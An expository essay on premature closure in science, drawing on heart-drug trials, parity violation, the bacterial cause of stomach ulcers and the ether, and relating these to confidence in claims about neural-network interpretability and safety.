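# Premature closure in science and what it warns about confidence in AI understanding

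## What it means to call a mechanism understood too early

By the late 1980s, doctors were widely prescribing drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors, because cardiologists believed those beats could trigger the electrical failure behind many sudden deaths (Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). In a randomised trial of two of these drugs, patients taking them died at about 2.5 times the rate of those on a placebo, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

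Closure is the point at which a field treats a question as answered and stops testing alternatives. It is premature if the evidence available at the time did not justify it, even if the answer turns out to be true. The question of whether closure is premature now arises in artificial intelligence, where researchers report that they have found the concepts inside a model, explained how it computes an answer, or shown that it is safe.

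The heart drugs also show that closure can be uneven. Leefmann adopts, for the sake of argument, an account by the philosopher Bennett Holman in which the experts never agreed. Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who promoted the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed the treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether approval trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats instead. The cardiologist Joel Morganroth, who had company support, built a coalition for counting beats. The FDA went along, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients. In 1987, other researchers began the trial that exposed the harm. Regulators and prescribers had treated the question as settled while some researchers still considered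 it open, so when someone writes that "the field" thought a matter settled, it helps to ask which people thought so and what they stopped doing.

Physicians use the term premature closure when a doctor reaches a first diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), an analysis of 100 errors by internists, ranks it as the most common cause, while lack of knowledge was seldom to blame. Because the study included only errors, it doesn't show how often doctors stop early and are right.

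In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure directly. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases each, some with a striking but misleading detail near the start, such as an old prostate cancer in a man who actually had cirrhosis of the liver. With the detail near the start, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reading time fell from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. When the detail came at the end, accuracy still fell, to 0.17, but reading time did not measurably change. Al Essa and colleagues concede that the students may have read on only to confirm their first idea. The instructions also told students to work fast because first impressions are often correct, which could have enlarged the effect.

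A later test or an autopsy can often settle whether a diagnosis was right. Science has no comparable check, so we have to judge premature closure by what the evidence at the time could and could not rule out.

### Rival hypotheses and the tests that separate them

A mechanism is the parts of a system and the way they interact to produce what it does. In the mechanism cardiologists had in mind, a heart attack damages the muscle and its electrical wiring, the damaged heart produces extra beats, and an extra beat occasionally triggers ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills. A rival hypothesis is a different explanation that fits the evidence gathered so far. The obvious rival was that extra beats are a sign of a badly diseased heart, and that the disease causes the deaths. Under both explanations, patients with more extra beats die more often, so no amount of counting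 beats and deaths could show which was right.

The trial settled whether to prescribe the drugs but left the role of the beats open. Suppressing the beats looks like a discriminating test, meaning one whose result should differ depending on which rival hypothesis is true. Deaths should fall if the beats kill and stay level if they are only a marker. Deaths rose instead, which neither hypothesis predicts by itself, so the drugs must have done harm in some other way. *Premature ventricular contractions* describes a 1992 review that treated the beats as markers of hidden heart disease and a 1993 review that put them in the causal chain leading to fibrillation.

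Physics has a cleaner case. Until 1956, physicists assumed parity conservation, the principle that the mirror image of any physical process can happen as readily as the process itself. In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, Lee and Yang (1956) reviewed the evidence and found good support for the principle in electromagnetism and in the strong force, which holds nuclei together. They found none for the weak interaction, which governs the radioactive process of beta decay, and called parity conservation there "only an extrapolated hypothesis unsupported by experimental evidence".

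Physicists had plenty of data on beta decay, and Lee and Yang showed why it did not help. Write C for the strength of the usual, parity-conserving part of the interaction and C′ for the strength of a possible part that does not conserve parity. Every quantity in the bulk of the existing experiments came out as a term proportional to |C|² plus a term proportional to |C′|², so data that fitted a theory with C alone fitted a mixture equally well. The mixture betrays itself only in terms that contain the product CC′, and those appear only when the experimenter measures something that changes sign in a mirror. Lee and Yang proposed lining up the spins of radioactive nuclei, such as cobalt-60, and counting the electrons that come out at each angle θ from the spin direction. The expected distribution is

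I(θ) dθ ∝ (1 + α cos θ) sin θ dθ,

where α is proportional to CC′. If parity holds, α is zero and equal numbers of electrons leave in the two opposite directions. Any imbalance proves that parity fails.

*Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) reported that experiment. According to *October 1956* (2022), a short history from the American Physical Society, Chien-Shiung Wu had enough data by December 1956 to show the violation, and experiments in the 1930s had already revealed it without anyone noticing. Parity is a symmetry, not a mechanism, but there can likewise be a large body of evidence for a mechanism, none of which distinguishes it from its rivals. If Wu had found α to be zero, physicists would have been right about parity, but they would have closed the question just as prematurely.

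### Errors that resemble premature closure

People are not always to blame for believing something false. An astronomer in 1800 who trusted Newton's theory of gravity believed a theory that is strictly false, but it had predicted the motions of the planets with great accuracy, and nobody had a serious rival theory or the instruments to expose its failures. Engineers still use classical physics to build bridges because, as eCampusOntario's *Scientific Method* notes, its equations are much simpler than those of general relativity.

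A person can also hold a true belief on poor evidence without closing the question prematurely. In early 1956, physicists were puzzling over two particles, the theta and the tau, which seemed to have the same mass and lifetime but decayed in ways that a single particle could not if parity was conserved. One possible explanation was that parity is not conserved. Anyone who concluded this from the puzzle alone would have been right, but on weak evidence. Lee and Yang did not take that argument seriously, because physicists knew so little about these particles, and instead treated the puzzle as a reason to investigate whether parity is conserved. The belief would have become premature closure only if it had led people to stop investigating.

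Premature closure also differs from ordinary error in a field that keeps testing. In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy announced that neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory 730 km away, appeared to travel 20 parts per million faster than light. The result was based on more than 15,000 detections, but it was wrong. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) records that the physicists published it to invite scrutiny. They repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got the same anomaly. Then ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, measured seven neutrinos travelling at a speed consistent with that of light. By June 2012 four experiments, including OPERA, agreed on that, and CERN attributed the original anomaly to a faulty element in OPERA's fibre-optic timing system, which more detections using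 the same system could not have revealed.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Scientists can stop believing an idea without deciding to stop working on it. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, traces this distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 separated the context of acceptance, where scientists choose among competing theories, from the context of pursuit, where they judge what deserves further work. People often pursue ideas that are far from acceptable, hoping these ideas may become acceptable later. The nineteenth-century chemist Edward Frankland did not accept the atomic theory as true but kept using it in his research.

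The parity episode shows roughly how large the gap can be. The physicist Richard Feynman bet against parity violation at 50 dollars to 1, which made sense only if he thought its chance was below about 2 per cent. Yet he had himself asked, at a conference that April, whether parity might fail. Wu dropped all her other plans to test it. Feynman's bet and Wu's decision were both reasonable, because an idea with a 2 per cent chance of being true can be well worth testing if the experiment is feasible and a positive result would change the field.

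Pursuing a hypothesis also takes money and years of people's careers, and no field can chase every rival. *Rationally warranted promise* therefore treats the choice of what to pursue as an economic one. The harm a mistake would do also matters. Leefmann describes the argument from inductive risk, which says that scientists deciding whether the evidence is sufficient must weigh the harm of endorsing a false hypothesis against the harm of rejecting a true one. A heart drug needs stronger evidence than mirror symmetry before anyone stops checking, because a wrong guess about the drug kills patients, while one about mirror symmetry injures nobody. Two well-informed people can therefore disagree about whether closure was premature, even when they have the same record. In the 1950s, for instance, doctors may have had grounds to stop believing that bacteria caused stomach ulcers, but no grounds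 to stop investigating the possibility.

### Four things people mean by "we understand it"

"We understand it" means at least that we can predict it. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack helped predict sudden death. *Preliminary report* (1989), an early publication from the drug trial, names them as a risk factor and states in the same sentence that nobody knew whether treatment lowered the risk.

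The claim that we can change it is stronger. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, and doctors took control over this one link in a supposed chain for control over the outcome, the number of deaths. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they had no verified evidence about deaths when they prescribed the drugs.

In most fields, claiming to know a mechanism is a stronger claim than claiming to predict or control something, because it takes more evidence. Someone has to show which parts do what and rule out other arrangements that would give the same result. Being able to change something does not establish how it works, since physicians gave aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. There are exceptions where control is harder to achieve than knowledge of the mechanism. Astronomers, for example, know how stars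 burn but cannot alter them.

The strongest claim is that we know the account leaves out nothing important. Cardiologists could have been right about every step from extra beat to fibrillation, and the drugs would still have killed people through an effect the account left out. No single successful experiment can establish this claim, because it concerns everything nobody has found. Support builds slowly, as people try to disprove the account and fail, and as its predictions hold in conditions unlike those that first suggested it.

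### Neural networks and what researchers look for inside them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a very long series of simple sums. It consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, usually from the layer before, and computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is a simple fixed rule, for example one that replaces any negative total with zero. The numbers w₁ to wₙ and b are weights (engineers call b a bias, but the network learns it in the same way). The result a is the unit's activation. Weights stay fixed once training is over, while activations change with every input. Training typically begins with random weights. A procedure compares the network's output with the desired output on a great many examples and nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error.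 Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn in this way to predict the next piece of a text.

Programmers choose how many layers a network has and how they connect, but not what the parts come to do. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that this organisation emerges during training, across millions or billions of learned numbers, and often remains unknown. Unlike physiologists, researchers with access to a model can read every weight and activation exactly and alter any of them at will, yet they may still be unable to explain what the numbers do together. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations.

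Kästner and Crook describe one example, in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and identified units that seemed to detect curves. To test whether the units instead recognised a limited set of curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the units still responded. One team member then built a curve detector by setting weights by hand to follow the design the team had inferred, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe enough test to justify confidence in the account. It is good evidence for a mechanism, but the account covers only about 50,000 of the several million weights in a network that is tiny by present standards.

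A safety property is a claim about what a model will or will not do across the situations it will meet, for example that an airport scanner will not let a gun through. Testing alone can rarely establish one. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, a failure that ordinary reliability tests gave no reason to expect. Testing every input is also impossible. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images is more than 360,000 digits long. Testers have to sample, but a safety property also covers the inputs they did not sample, so establishing one requires some reason to believe that none of those inputs would cause an important failure.

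## Stomach ulcers and a rival hypothesis dropped before it was refuted

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below it. In the mid-twentieth century, perhaps one person in ten in developed countries had one, and about a tenth of those had surgery, according to PLOS Blogs' *Pylori Story #1*. Doctors mostly blamed stomach acid. The main cause turned out to be a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two doctors from Perth, Australia, won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for the discovery.

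The bacterial hypothesis was much older than their work. Microscopists had found bacteria in ulcerated stomachs by 1875, and histories of the subject usually describe two rival hypotheses from then on. The acid hypothesis was that gastric juice eats into the stomach wall, and the bacterial hypothesis was that an infection causes the sore. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) point out in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* that the choice was rarely that neat. By the 1940s many doctors expected ulcers to have several causes, including stress and an "ulcer personality". One theory from 1950 expressed the risk as a ratio between everything that promotes ulcers and the body's resistance to them. Its proponents treated acid as essential and did not mention bacteria.

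### Why acid looked like enough

Karl Schwarz coined the dictum "No acid, no ulcer" in 1910, and doctors repeated it for most of the century. In the 1930s the American surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity alone could produce ulcers. In 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation to cut the vagus nerve, which stimulates the stomach to secrete acid. Patients got better, and until the late 1970s no other treatment worked as reliably with so few side effects. Drugs that suppress acid then healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers without surgery, against about 30 per cent on a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*.

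So doctors had reason to think that ulcers need acid, that acid can cause them, and that removing it heals them. All of this is compatible with a bacterial cause. If an infection weakened the lining and acid then burned through the weak spot, there would be no ulcer without acid, and cutting the vagus nerve would heal the ulcer without curing the infection. Dragstedt's experiments showed that enough acid can cause ulcers, but they didn't show whether this is what happens in most patients.

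Ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. These relapses did not distinguish between the hypotheses either, though they look like a clue in hindsight, because someone whose stomach permanently made too much acid would also relapse. To tell the hypotheses apart, someone had to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers stayed away after acid suppression ended. Until then, every success in lowering acid raised confidence in the acid hypothesis without counting against the bacterial one.

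### Palmer's biopsies

In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported on a search for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints. He took samples of the stomach lining through a suction tube and found no bacteria living there. He concluded that the spiral bacteria in earlier reports had come from the mouth and had multiplied only after death or close to an ulcer.

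Probably more than half of Americans carried *H. pylori* at the time, so Palmer should have found it in several hundred of his subjects. Much of the blame for his missing it has fallen on his stain. Pathologists dye thin slices of tissue so that structures show up under the microscope, and Palmer used hematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue and most of the rest pink. Šešelja and Straßer acknowledge in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that this stain is excellent for showing the structure of tissue. But it leaves *H. pylori* as faint curved marks on a busy background, whereas silver stains turn the bacteria black.

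However, pathologists who knew what to look for later found spiral bacteria in about 43 per cent of 310 stomach biopsies, and could make out the faint bacteria in sections with Palmer's stain. Poor samples may have contributed to his result, because good stomach biopsies became available only with flexible endoscopes in the 1970s, according to PathologyOutlines' *Helicobacter pylori, a carcinogen of gastric cancer*. Nobody has fully explained how Palmer found none. A search that finds no bacteria is informative only if the same method finds bacteria in tissue known to contain them.

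Palmer cited a paper that had stressed the importance of using a silver stain rather than the one he later chose. In *The Presence of Spirochetes In Human Gastric Mucosa*, Freedberg and Barron (1940) had used silver to examine tissue from stomachs that surgeons had removed, and found spiral bacteria in roughly 40 per cent of the specimens. Syphilis researchers also routinely used silver to find the spiral bacterium that causes that disease.

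Freedberg and Barron's evidence for a bacterial cause was weak, though. They found the organisms mainly in stomachs with ulcers or cancers, in or near the damaged area, and rarely in patients whose only ulcer was in the duodenum. This pattern would be expected whether the bacteria caused the damage or moved in afterwards, and Freedberg and Barron saw no evidence that the organisms caused disease. A careful reader in 1954 could have known that Palmer's negative result was unreliable, but would have found little positive evidence for a bacterial cause.

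### The popular account and Zollman's model

In the usual account, researchers pursued both hypotheses until 1954, when Palmer's paper persuaded them to drop the bacterial one. Radomski and colleagues trace this account mainly to Warren and Marshall. In a history of the field, Marshall and three Japanese colleagues describe gastric bacteriology after Palmer's paper as closed to the world "as if frozen in ice".

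The philosopher Kevin Zollman based a mathematical model on this account in 2010. He thought the individual scientists had behaved sensibly in believing a large and apparently careful study. The field still went wrong, and Zollman wanted to know whether it might have done better if fewer people had heard about Palmer's study.

In the model, a group of scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, which one can think of as treating acid and treating bacteria. Each method has a fixed chance of success that nobody knows. In Zollman's main simulations it is 0.5 for the better method and 0.499 for the worse. Each scientist estimates a method's chance of success as

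α / (α + β),

where α and β start as random numbers between 0 and 4 and work like tallies of past successes and failures. In every round she picks the method she currently rates higher, tries it 1,000 times and gets s successes. She then raises α by s and β by 1,000 − s, and updates in the same way on the results of every colleague she is linked to. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

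The trouble comes from the rule that nobody tries a method she thinks is worse. The better method produces on average one more success per 1,000 tries, while luck alone typically shifts the count by about 16. Suppose the scientists using the better method have a bad run, and their estimate of its success rate drops to 0.48. If everybody sees those results, everybody switches to the worse method. Their estimate for that method then settles near 0.499, which is higher than 0.48, so they never go back and discover the mistake. If the scientists instead form a ring in which each hears only from her two neighbours, the bad results spread slowly, and scientists further round the ring keep using the better method long enough to produce more data on it.

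In Zollman's simulations, the ring found the better method most often. A wheel, with one central scientist linked to all the others, came second, and a group in which everyone shared everything came last. Stubbornness could substitute for isolation. When Zollman allowed much larger starting values of α and β, so that changing anyone's mind took far more evidence, the fully connected group did best. Scientists who were both stubborn and isolated often failed to agree within the time allowed. He concluded that a field needs differences of opinion that last for a while and then end.

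On this reading, Palmer's paper was the bad run that everybody saw, but the model fits his case only loosely. In the model, more trials correct for bad luck. Palmer's stain would have kept missing bacteria however many biopsies he took, just as measuring more neutrinos would not have exposed the faulty timing at OPERA. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner also found, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), that the advantage of sparse networks disappears under many changes to the model's parameters, and nobody knows which values would describe ulcer research in 1954.

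### What ulcer researchers wrote before 1954

Another problem with the account is that Palmer may have had few believers to dissuade. Radomski and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 indexed under the causes of peptic ulcer. They obtained 162 usable papers, searched them for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch", and read each occurrence in context. Four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Only one, a 1946 study by Barber and Franklin, discussed the idea in any detail, while the other three listed it among many. The string "acid" appeared in 145.

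The counts for "acid" and "bacter" are not quite comparable. A paper counted for "acid" may not blame acid for ulcers, since it may only mention "antacid" or "amino acid". The search for "bacter" would miss a paper on streptococcal infection that contained no word with those letters. But the argument depends on the four papers found for "bacter", and a handful of missed papers would not amount to an active line of research.

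Other limits matter more. The sample is in English and mostly American, with 132 of the 184 papers that the search originally found coming from the United States. Software assigned 80 of the tags without human supervision. Published papers also don't show what work researchers proposed but nobody funded. Radomski and colleagues could not establish how often other scientists cited Palmer, because citation records from the period are too sparse, so they cannot rule out that he discouraged people who might have revived the idea. In their broader search of PubMed, "peptic ulcer" appeared together with a word beginning "bacter" in 10 of 2,579 records from 1943 to 1953 and 13 of 3,251 from 1954 to 1964. The share was about 0.4 per cent in both periods. It did not visibly drop after Palmer because there was already almost no work on the idea, and most of the ten earlier records had nothing to do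 with bacteria as a cause.

The reasons the bacterial hypothesis had faded are less certain. Part of the reason is that its supporters had backed the wrong bacteria. Early in the century Fenton Turck blamed *Bacillus coli* and Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci, but other researchers could not reproduce either man's results. Rosenow also thought that the infection began in the teeth or tonsils and spread through the blood, so he recommended surgically removing the source. Doctors came to see this as dangerous and impractical, and by 1940 the theory was discredited. These failures counted against particular bacteria and a particular route of infection, but left open the possibility that some other bacterium, living in the stomach itself, was responsible.

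Meanwhile, ulcers had become common among soldiers in the Second World War, which drew attention to stress as a cause, and surgeons were getting good results with vagotomy. Researchers still occasionally reported bacteria in the stomach but assumed they had got there by accident. If Palmer had any effect, he probably reassured doctors who had already stopped looking for a bacterial cause.

Zollman's argument therefore loses ulcers, its best historical example of a field that went wrong by sharing a misleading result too widely. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find. They add that wide circulation gives more people the chance to notice a mistake, so it is odd to suppose that everyone read Palmer and no one noticed the problem with the stain. Šešelja and Straßer think ulcer researchers shared too little information. Zollman's model still shows that too much sharing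 could do harm under some conditions, but it no longer explains what happened to the bacterial hypothesis.

### What Warren and Marshall found

In 1979 Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed a blue line on the surface of an inflamed piece of stomach. Under high magnification the line was a mass of small curved bacteria, which a silver stain showed much more clearly. Marshall, a trainee looking for a research project, joined him in 1981. At first they could not grow the organism. Laboratory staff treated the samples like throat swabs and threw the plates away if nothing had appeared after 48 hours. Over the Easter holiday of 1982, the plate from the 35th attempt stayed in the incubator for about five days and produced colonies.

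Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, reported finding the bacteria in 58 of 100 consecutive patients who had come for an endoscopy. According to Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, all 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer had the bacteria, as did 77 per cent of those with a gastric ulcer and half of those whose stomachs looked normal. Infection alone is therefore not enough to cause an ulcer. The bacteria might also have been harmless and merely thrived in inflamed stomachs, although one might then have expected them to be especially common at the edges of ulcers, and they were not. Marshall and Warren wrote that "cause-and-effect cannot be proved in a study of this kind".

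Marshall tried to infect pigs and failed. In July 1984 (the date given in the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*), he drank a culture of the bacteria himself, after an endoscopy had shown that his stomach was healthy. The dose was about a billion organisms, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005). He felt well for five days and then developed bad breath, nausea and vomiting. A biopsy on the tenth day showed large numbers of the bacteria and severe gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining). The symptoms went away on their own after two weeks.

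Kao (2000) writes in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* that Marshall developed stomach ulcers and cured them with antibiotics, but he never had an ulcer. His experiment on himself, which had no control, showed that the bacteria can settle in a healthy stomach and inflame it. This seriously weakened the beliefs that stomach acid kills all bacteria and that bacteria colonise only damaged tissue. It did not show that the bacteria cause ulcers, and most people who carry them never get one.

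### Killing the bacteria

Clinical trials could answer that question because doctors could remove the suspected cause with antibiotics. Marshall and others randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to an acid-suppressing drug or to bismuth, a metal compound that harms the bacteria. Patients in both groups also received either an antibiotic or a placebo. In results published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of patients who were still infected and 21 per cent of those who were not. Critics replied that bismuth might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining. Bismuth also blackens stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were taking.

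Hentschel and colleagues (1993), working in Austria, removed both difficulties by leaving out the bismuth. In *Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole*, they studied 104 infected patients with recurring duodenal ulcers. All of the patients received ranitidine, an acid-suppressing drug, for six or ten weeks. Half also received two antibiotics for 12 days, and the other half received identical-looking placebos.

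| | Antibiotics and ranitidine | Placebo and ranitidine |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria eradicated | 46 of 52 (89%) | 1 of 52 (2%) |
| Ulcer healed at six weeks | 48 of 52 (92%) | 39 of 52 (75%) |
| Ulcer returned within 12 months | 4 of 50 (8%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |

Ulcers healed within six weeks in three-quarters of the patients given ranitidine and a placebo, so a doctor looking only at healing would have thought ranitidine a success. Within a year, nearly all of these patients had an ulcer again. Adding antibiotics improved healing only modestly but greatly reduced recurrence, as the bacterial hypothesis predicts. When Hentschel and colleagues regrouped the patients by whether the bacteria were gone, ulcers had returned in 1 of 46 patients without the bacteria and 45 of 53 with them. This comparison was not randomised, but its result agrees with the randomised comparison of antibiotics and placebo.

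The trial settled the question for recurrent duodenal ulcers in infected people, but it did not show that infection causes every ulcer. Thagard notes that aspirin and similar painkillers cause about a third of gastric ulcers. The doctors who studied acid were also partly right. Acid was part of the mechanism, though their account left out what made the ulcers return. In a Dutch trial that Thagard describes, bismuth and two antibiotics cured 83 per cent of patients, and adding an acid suppressant raised this to 98 per cent.

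### How long doctors resisted

Kao writes that the medical community at first "widely ridiculed" the discovery, and good anecdotes support this. In 1983 the Australian gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's abstract, although it accepted 59 of 67 submissions. The editor of *The Lancet* had trouble finding reviewers who thought the 1984 paper was important. Martin Blaser, a specialist in infectious diseases, thought a talk by Marshall was "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard".

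Kimball Atwood, an American physician, calls the story of long resistance a myth and argues that doctors accepted the bacterial explanation quickly once trials supported it. The dates mostly support him. *The Lancet* published the paper within about five months of receiving it, and other groups confirmed the link between the bacteria and ulcers within a year or so. Blaser later became a leading researcher on *H. pylori*. In February 1994, a year after the Austrian trial appeared, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers. Acceptance took about six years from the 1988 trial, and in that time researchers dealt with a reasonable objection about bismuth.

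Disbelief in 1984 was defensible because the available drugs healed ulcers, half of the people with normal-looking stomachs carried the bacteria, and nobody had yet published a trial of killing the bacteria. Many sceptics also tested the claim, as sceptics should. David Forman, a cancer researcher, thought it "totally crazy" but worth disproving, and came to accept it. Some sceptics remained in 1995. According to PLOS Blogs, about 90 per cent of Americans still blamed ulcers on stress or worry that year.

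Atwood also defends the profession's earlier record. In his post for Science-Based Medicine, he argues that dogma did not delay the discovery, because it had to wait for flexible endoscopes and methods of culturing hard-to-grow bacteria. He is probably right about culturing, since nobody cultured any member of the *Helicobacter* family until 1968. His argument about obtaining tissue is weaker, because Palmer had collected samples from more than a thousand living people by 1954. The samples may have been poor, but Palmer thought they were good enough to draw conclusions from.

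### Whether the idea was worth pursuing in the 1950s

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, did pursue the rival hypothesis. He began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed success in about 30,000 patients. In 1967 he proposed a trial to the Greek health minister, with 50 patients at a state hospital taking his pills and 50 receiving the usual treatment. He wrote that it was understandable that officials might not approve his medicine, but "their refusal to test it is not." No trial took place, and the following year a medical disciplinary committee fined him.

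Atwood thinks that Lykoudis was treated unfairly but warns against drawing an easy moral. Lykoudis had never seen or grown the bacteria he blamed, and his surviving notes do not record how each patient fared. Many people with worthless cures also offer testimonials and ask for a trial. Antibiotics have side effects, and a doctor who does not know which organism to attack can hardly know which drug to choose. These are good reasons not to prescribe the pills, but weaker reasons to refuse a trial with 100 patients when the disease is so common.

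Checking Palmer's finding would have been even easier. If half of the population carried the bacteria and a silver stain reliably showed them, the chance of finding none in 20 people picked at random would have been about one in a million. Finding the bacteria would have removed the main evidence that they cannot live in the stomach, though it would not have shown that they cause ulcers.

Šešelja and Straßer argue on grounds like these that the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing in the 1950s, even after Palmer. They ask whether its supporters had a reasonable answer to the apparent refutation and a useful way to continue the research. Freedberg and Barron's work on silver staining provided the answer. To continue the research, scientists could have repeated the search with silver or, by the end of the decade, studied how antibiotics affected ulcers. In Belgium, Charles Lieber and André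 Lefèvre had already found that an antibiotic stopped the breakdown of urea in the stomach, a sign that bacteria were living there. With so little positive evidence, most doctors could reasonably doubt that bacteria cause ulcers, but their doubt did not justify leaving the hypothesis almost entirely untested.

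## The ether and a wrong assumption inside a successful theory

In the late nineteenth century, physicists believed that an invisible substance called the ether filled all of space and carried light, much as air carries sound. They were as sure of it as doctors later were that stomach acid caused ulcers. Unlike the doctors, they kept testing their idea, and their theory of light made predictions that repeatedly came true. Physicists still use the theory's equations, but they gave up the ether early in the twentieth century.

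### Why light seemed to need a medium

James Clerk Maxwell, the Scottish physicist who worked out that light is an electromagnetic wave, argued for the ether in an 1878 encyclopaedia article, *Ether*. He started from interference. When a beam of light is split in two and the halves travel by different routes to the same screen, either half alone lights up the whole screen, but together they leave some places dark. Maxwell reasoned that light is not a substance, because two substances cannot annihilate each other. But a movement one way can cancel an equal movement the other way, and he took quantities that cancel like this to measure "processes taking place in a substance".

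The substance could not be an ordinary one. Experiments with polarised light had shown that the vibration is at right angles to the beam. Air cannot transmit sideways vibrations, and sound travels through it about a million times slower than light. Glass can transmit them, but still far too slowly. The argument therefore ran roughly as follows:

1. Light is a wave, because it interferes.
2. It takes time to cross space and carries energy on the way.
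3. Every wave is a movement of some material substance.
4. No ordinary substance could carry this one.
5. So a special substance fills space.

The third premise was wrong. Light is a wave in the electromagnetic field, and physicists no longer think of the field as the movement of some underlying material. The first premise has also become more complicated, because in quantum theory light has some of the properties of particles, but the interference is real.

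The British physicist Oliver Lodge still defended the third premise thirty years after Maxwell's article. "Waves we cannot have, unless they be waves in something," wrote Lodge (1909), in *The Ether of Space*. A page later he gave the mathematician's definition of a wave, which is any quantity y that satisfies

∂²y/∂t² = v² ∂²y/∂x²,

where t is time, x is position and v is the speed of the wave. He agreed that nothing less general would cover every case. The equation relates how y changes over time to how it varies from place to place, and it leaves open what y is. Physicists had taken the third premise from familiar examples such as water, air and stretched strings. Those examples were good evidence about mechanical waves, but whether light was a mechanical wave was the point in dispute.

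Maxwell had better support than analogy for other parts of his theory. He used purely electrical measurements to calculate how fast an electromagnetic disturbance should travel, and the result matched the speed of light about as closely as the measurements matched one another. He inferred that light and electromagnetism shared a single medium, which made the medium seem more credible because it now accounted for both. In 1888 Heinrich Hertz detected electromagnetic waves produced by electrical sparks, and experimenters could soon reflect, bend and focus them like light. These results strongly supported Maxwell's equations, and physicists also counted them as evidence for the ether.

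Maxwell knew that ethers had a poor record. Earlier thinkers had invented them for the planets to swim in and to carry sensations around the body, until ethers had filled all space "three or four times over". Only the ether for light had survived. Maxwell still concluded that there could be "no doubt" that a material substance occupies the space between the planets and stars.

### Maxwell's figures for the ether

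Maxwell also calculated how stiff and how dense the ether was. He began with a measurement of the heat that sunlight delivers to a square centimetre of ground. Dividing by the speed of light gave him the energy in each cubic centimetre of sunlit space, and scaling this up for the region close to the sun gave 1.886 ergs. (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.) If this is the energy of a vibrating substance, then

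E = ½ρc²(2πA/λ)²,

where E is the energy per cubic centimetre, ρ the density of the ether, c the speed of light, λ the wavelength and A the amplitude, or how far the ether moves from its resting place. Nobody had measured A. Maxwell borrowed an assumption from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, that it is no more than a hundredth of the wavelength. That makes 2πA/λ about 1/16 and leaves ρ as the only unknown.

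Maxwell then got the arithmetic wrong. The editor of his collected papers gave the correct figures in a footnote, and they follow from Maxwell's data.

| | As Maxwell printed it | As the editor corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest sideways stress (dynes per square centimetre) | 30.176 | 60.352 |
| Rigidity (dynes per square centimetre) | 842.8 | 965.632 |
| Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | 9.36 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

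The corrected ether is about a billionth as rigid as steel. Its rigidity is calculated to six significant figures, but the calculation depends on a guess about the wave's amplitude. If the amplitude were a thousandth of the wavelength instead of a hundredth, both the density and the rigidity would be a hundred times greater.

Lodge later calculated the ether's density as about 10¹² grams per cubic centimetre, or a thousand tons per cubic millimetre. He assumed that electrons are structures in the ether, like knots in a string, and divided an electron's mass by its volume. His figure is about 10³⁰ times Maxwell's, but the two do not strictly contradict each other. Thomson had set only an upper limit on the amplitude, which makes Maxwell's density a minimum. With Lodge's density, the same formula gives an amplitude of about 10⁻¹⁷ of a wavelength, as Lodge calculated, so sunlight was compatible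 with both densities.

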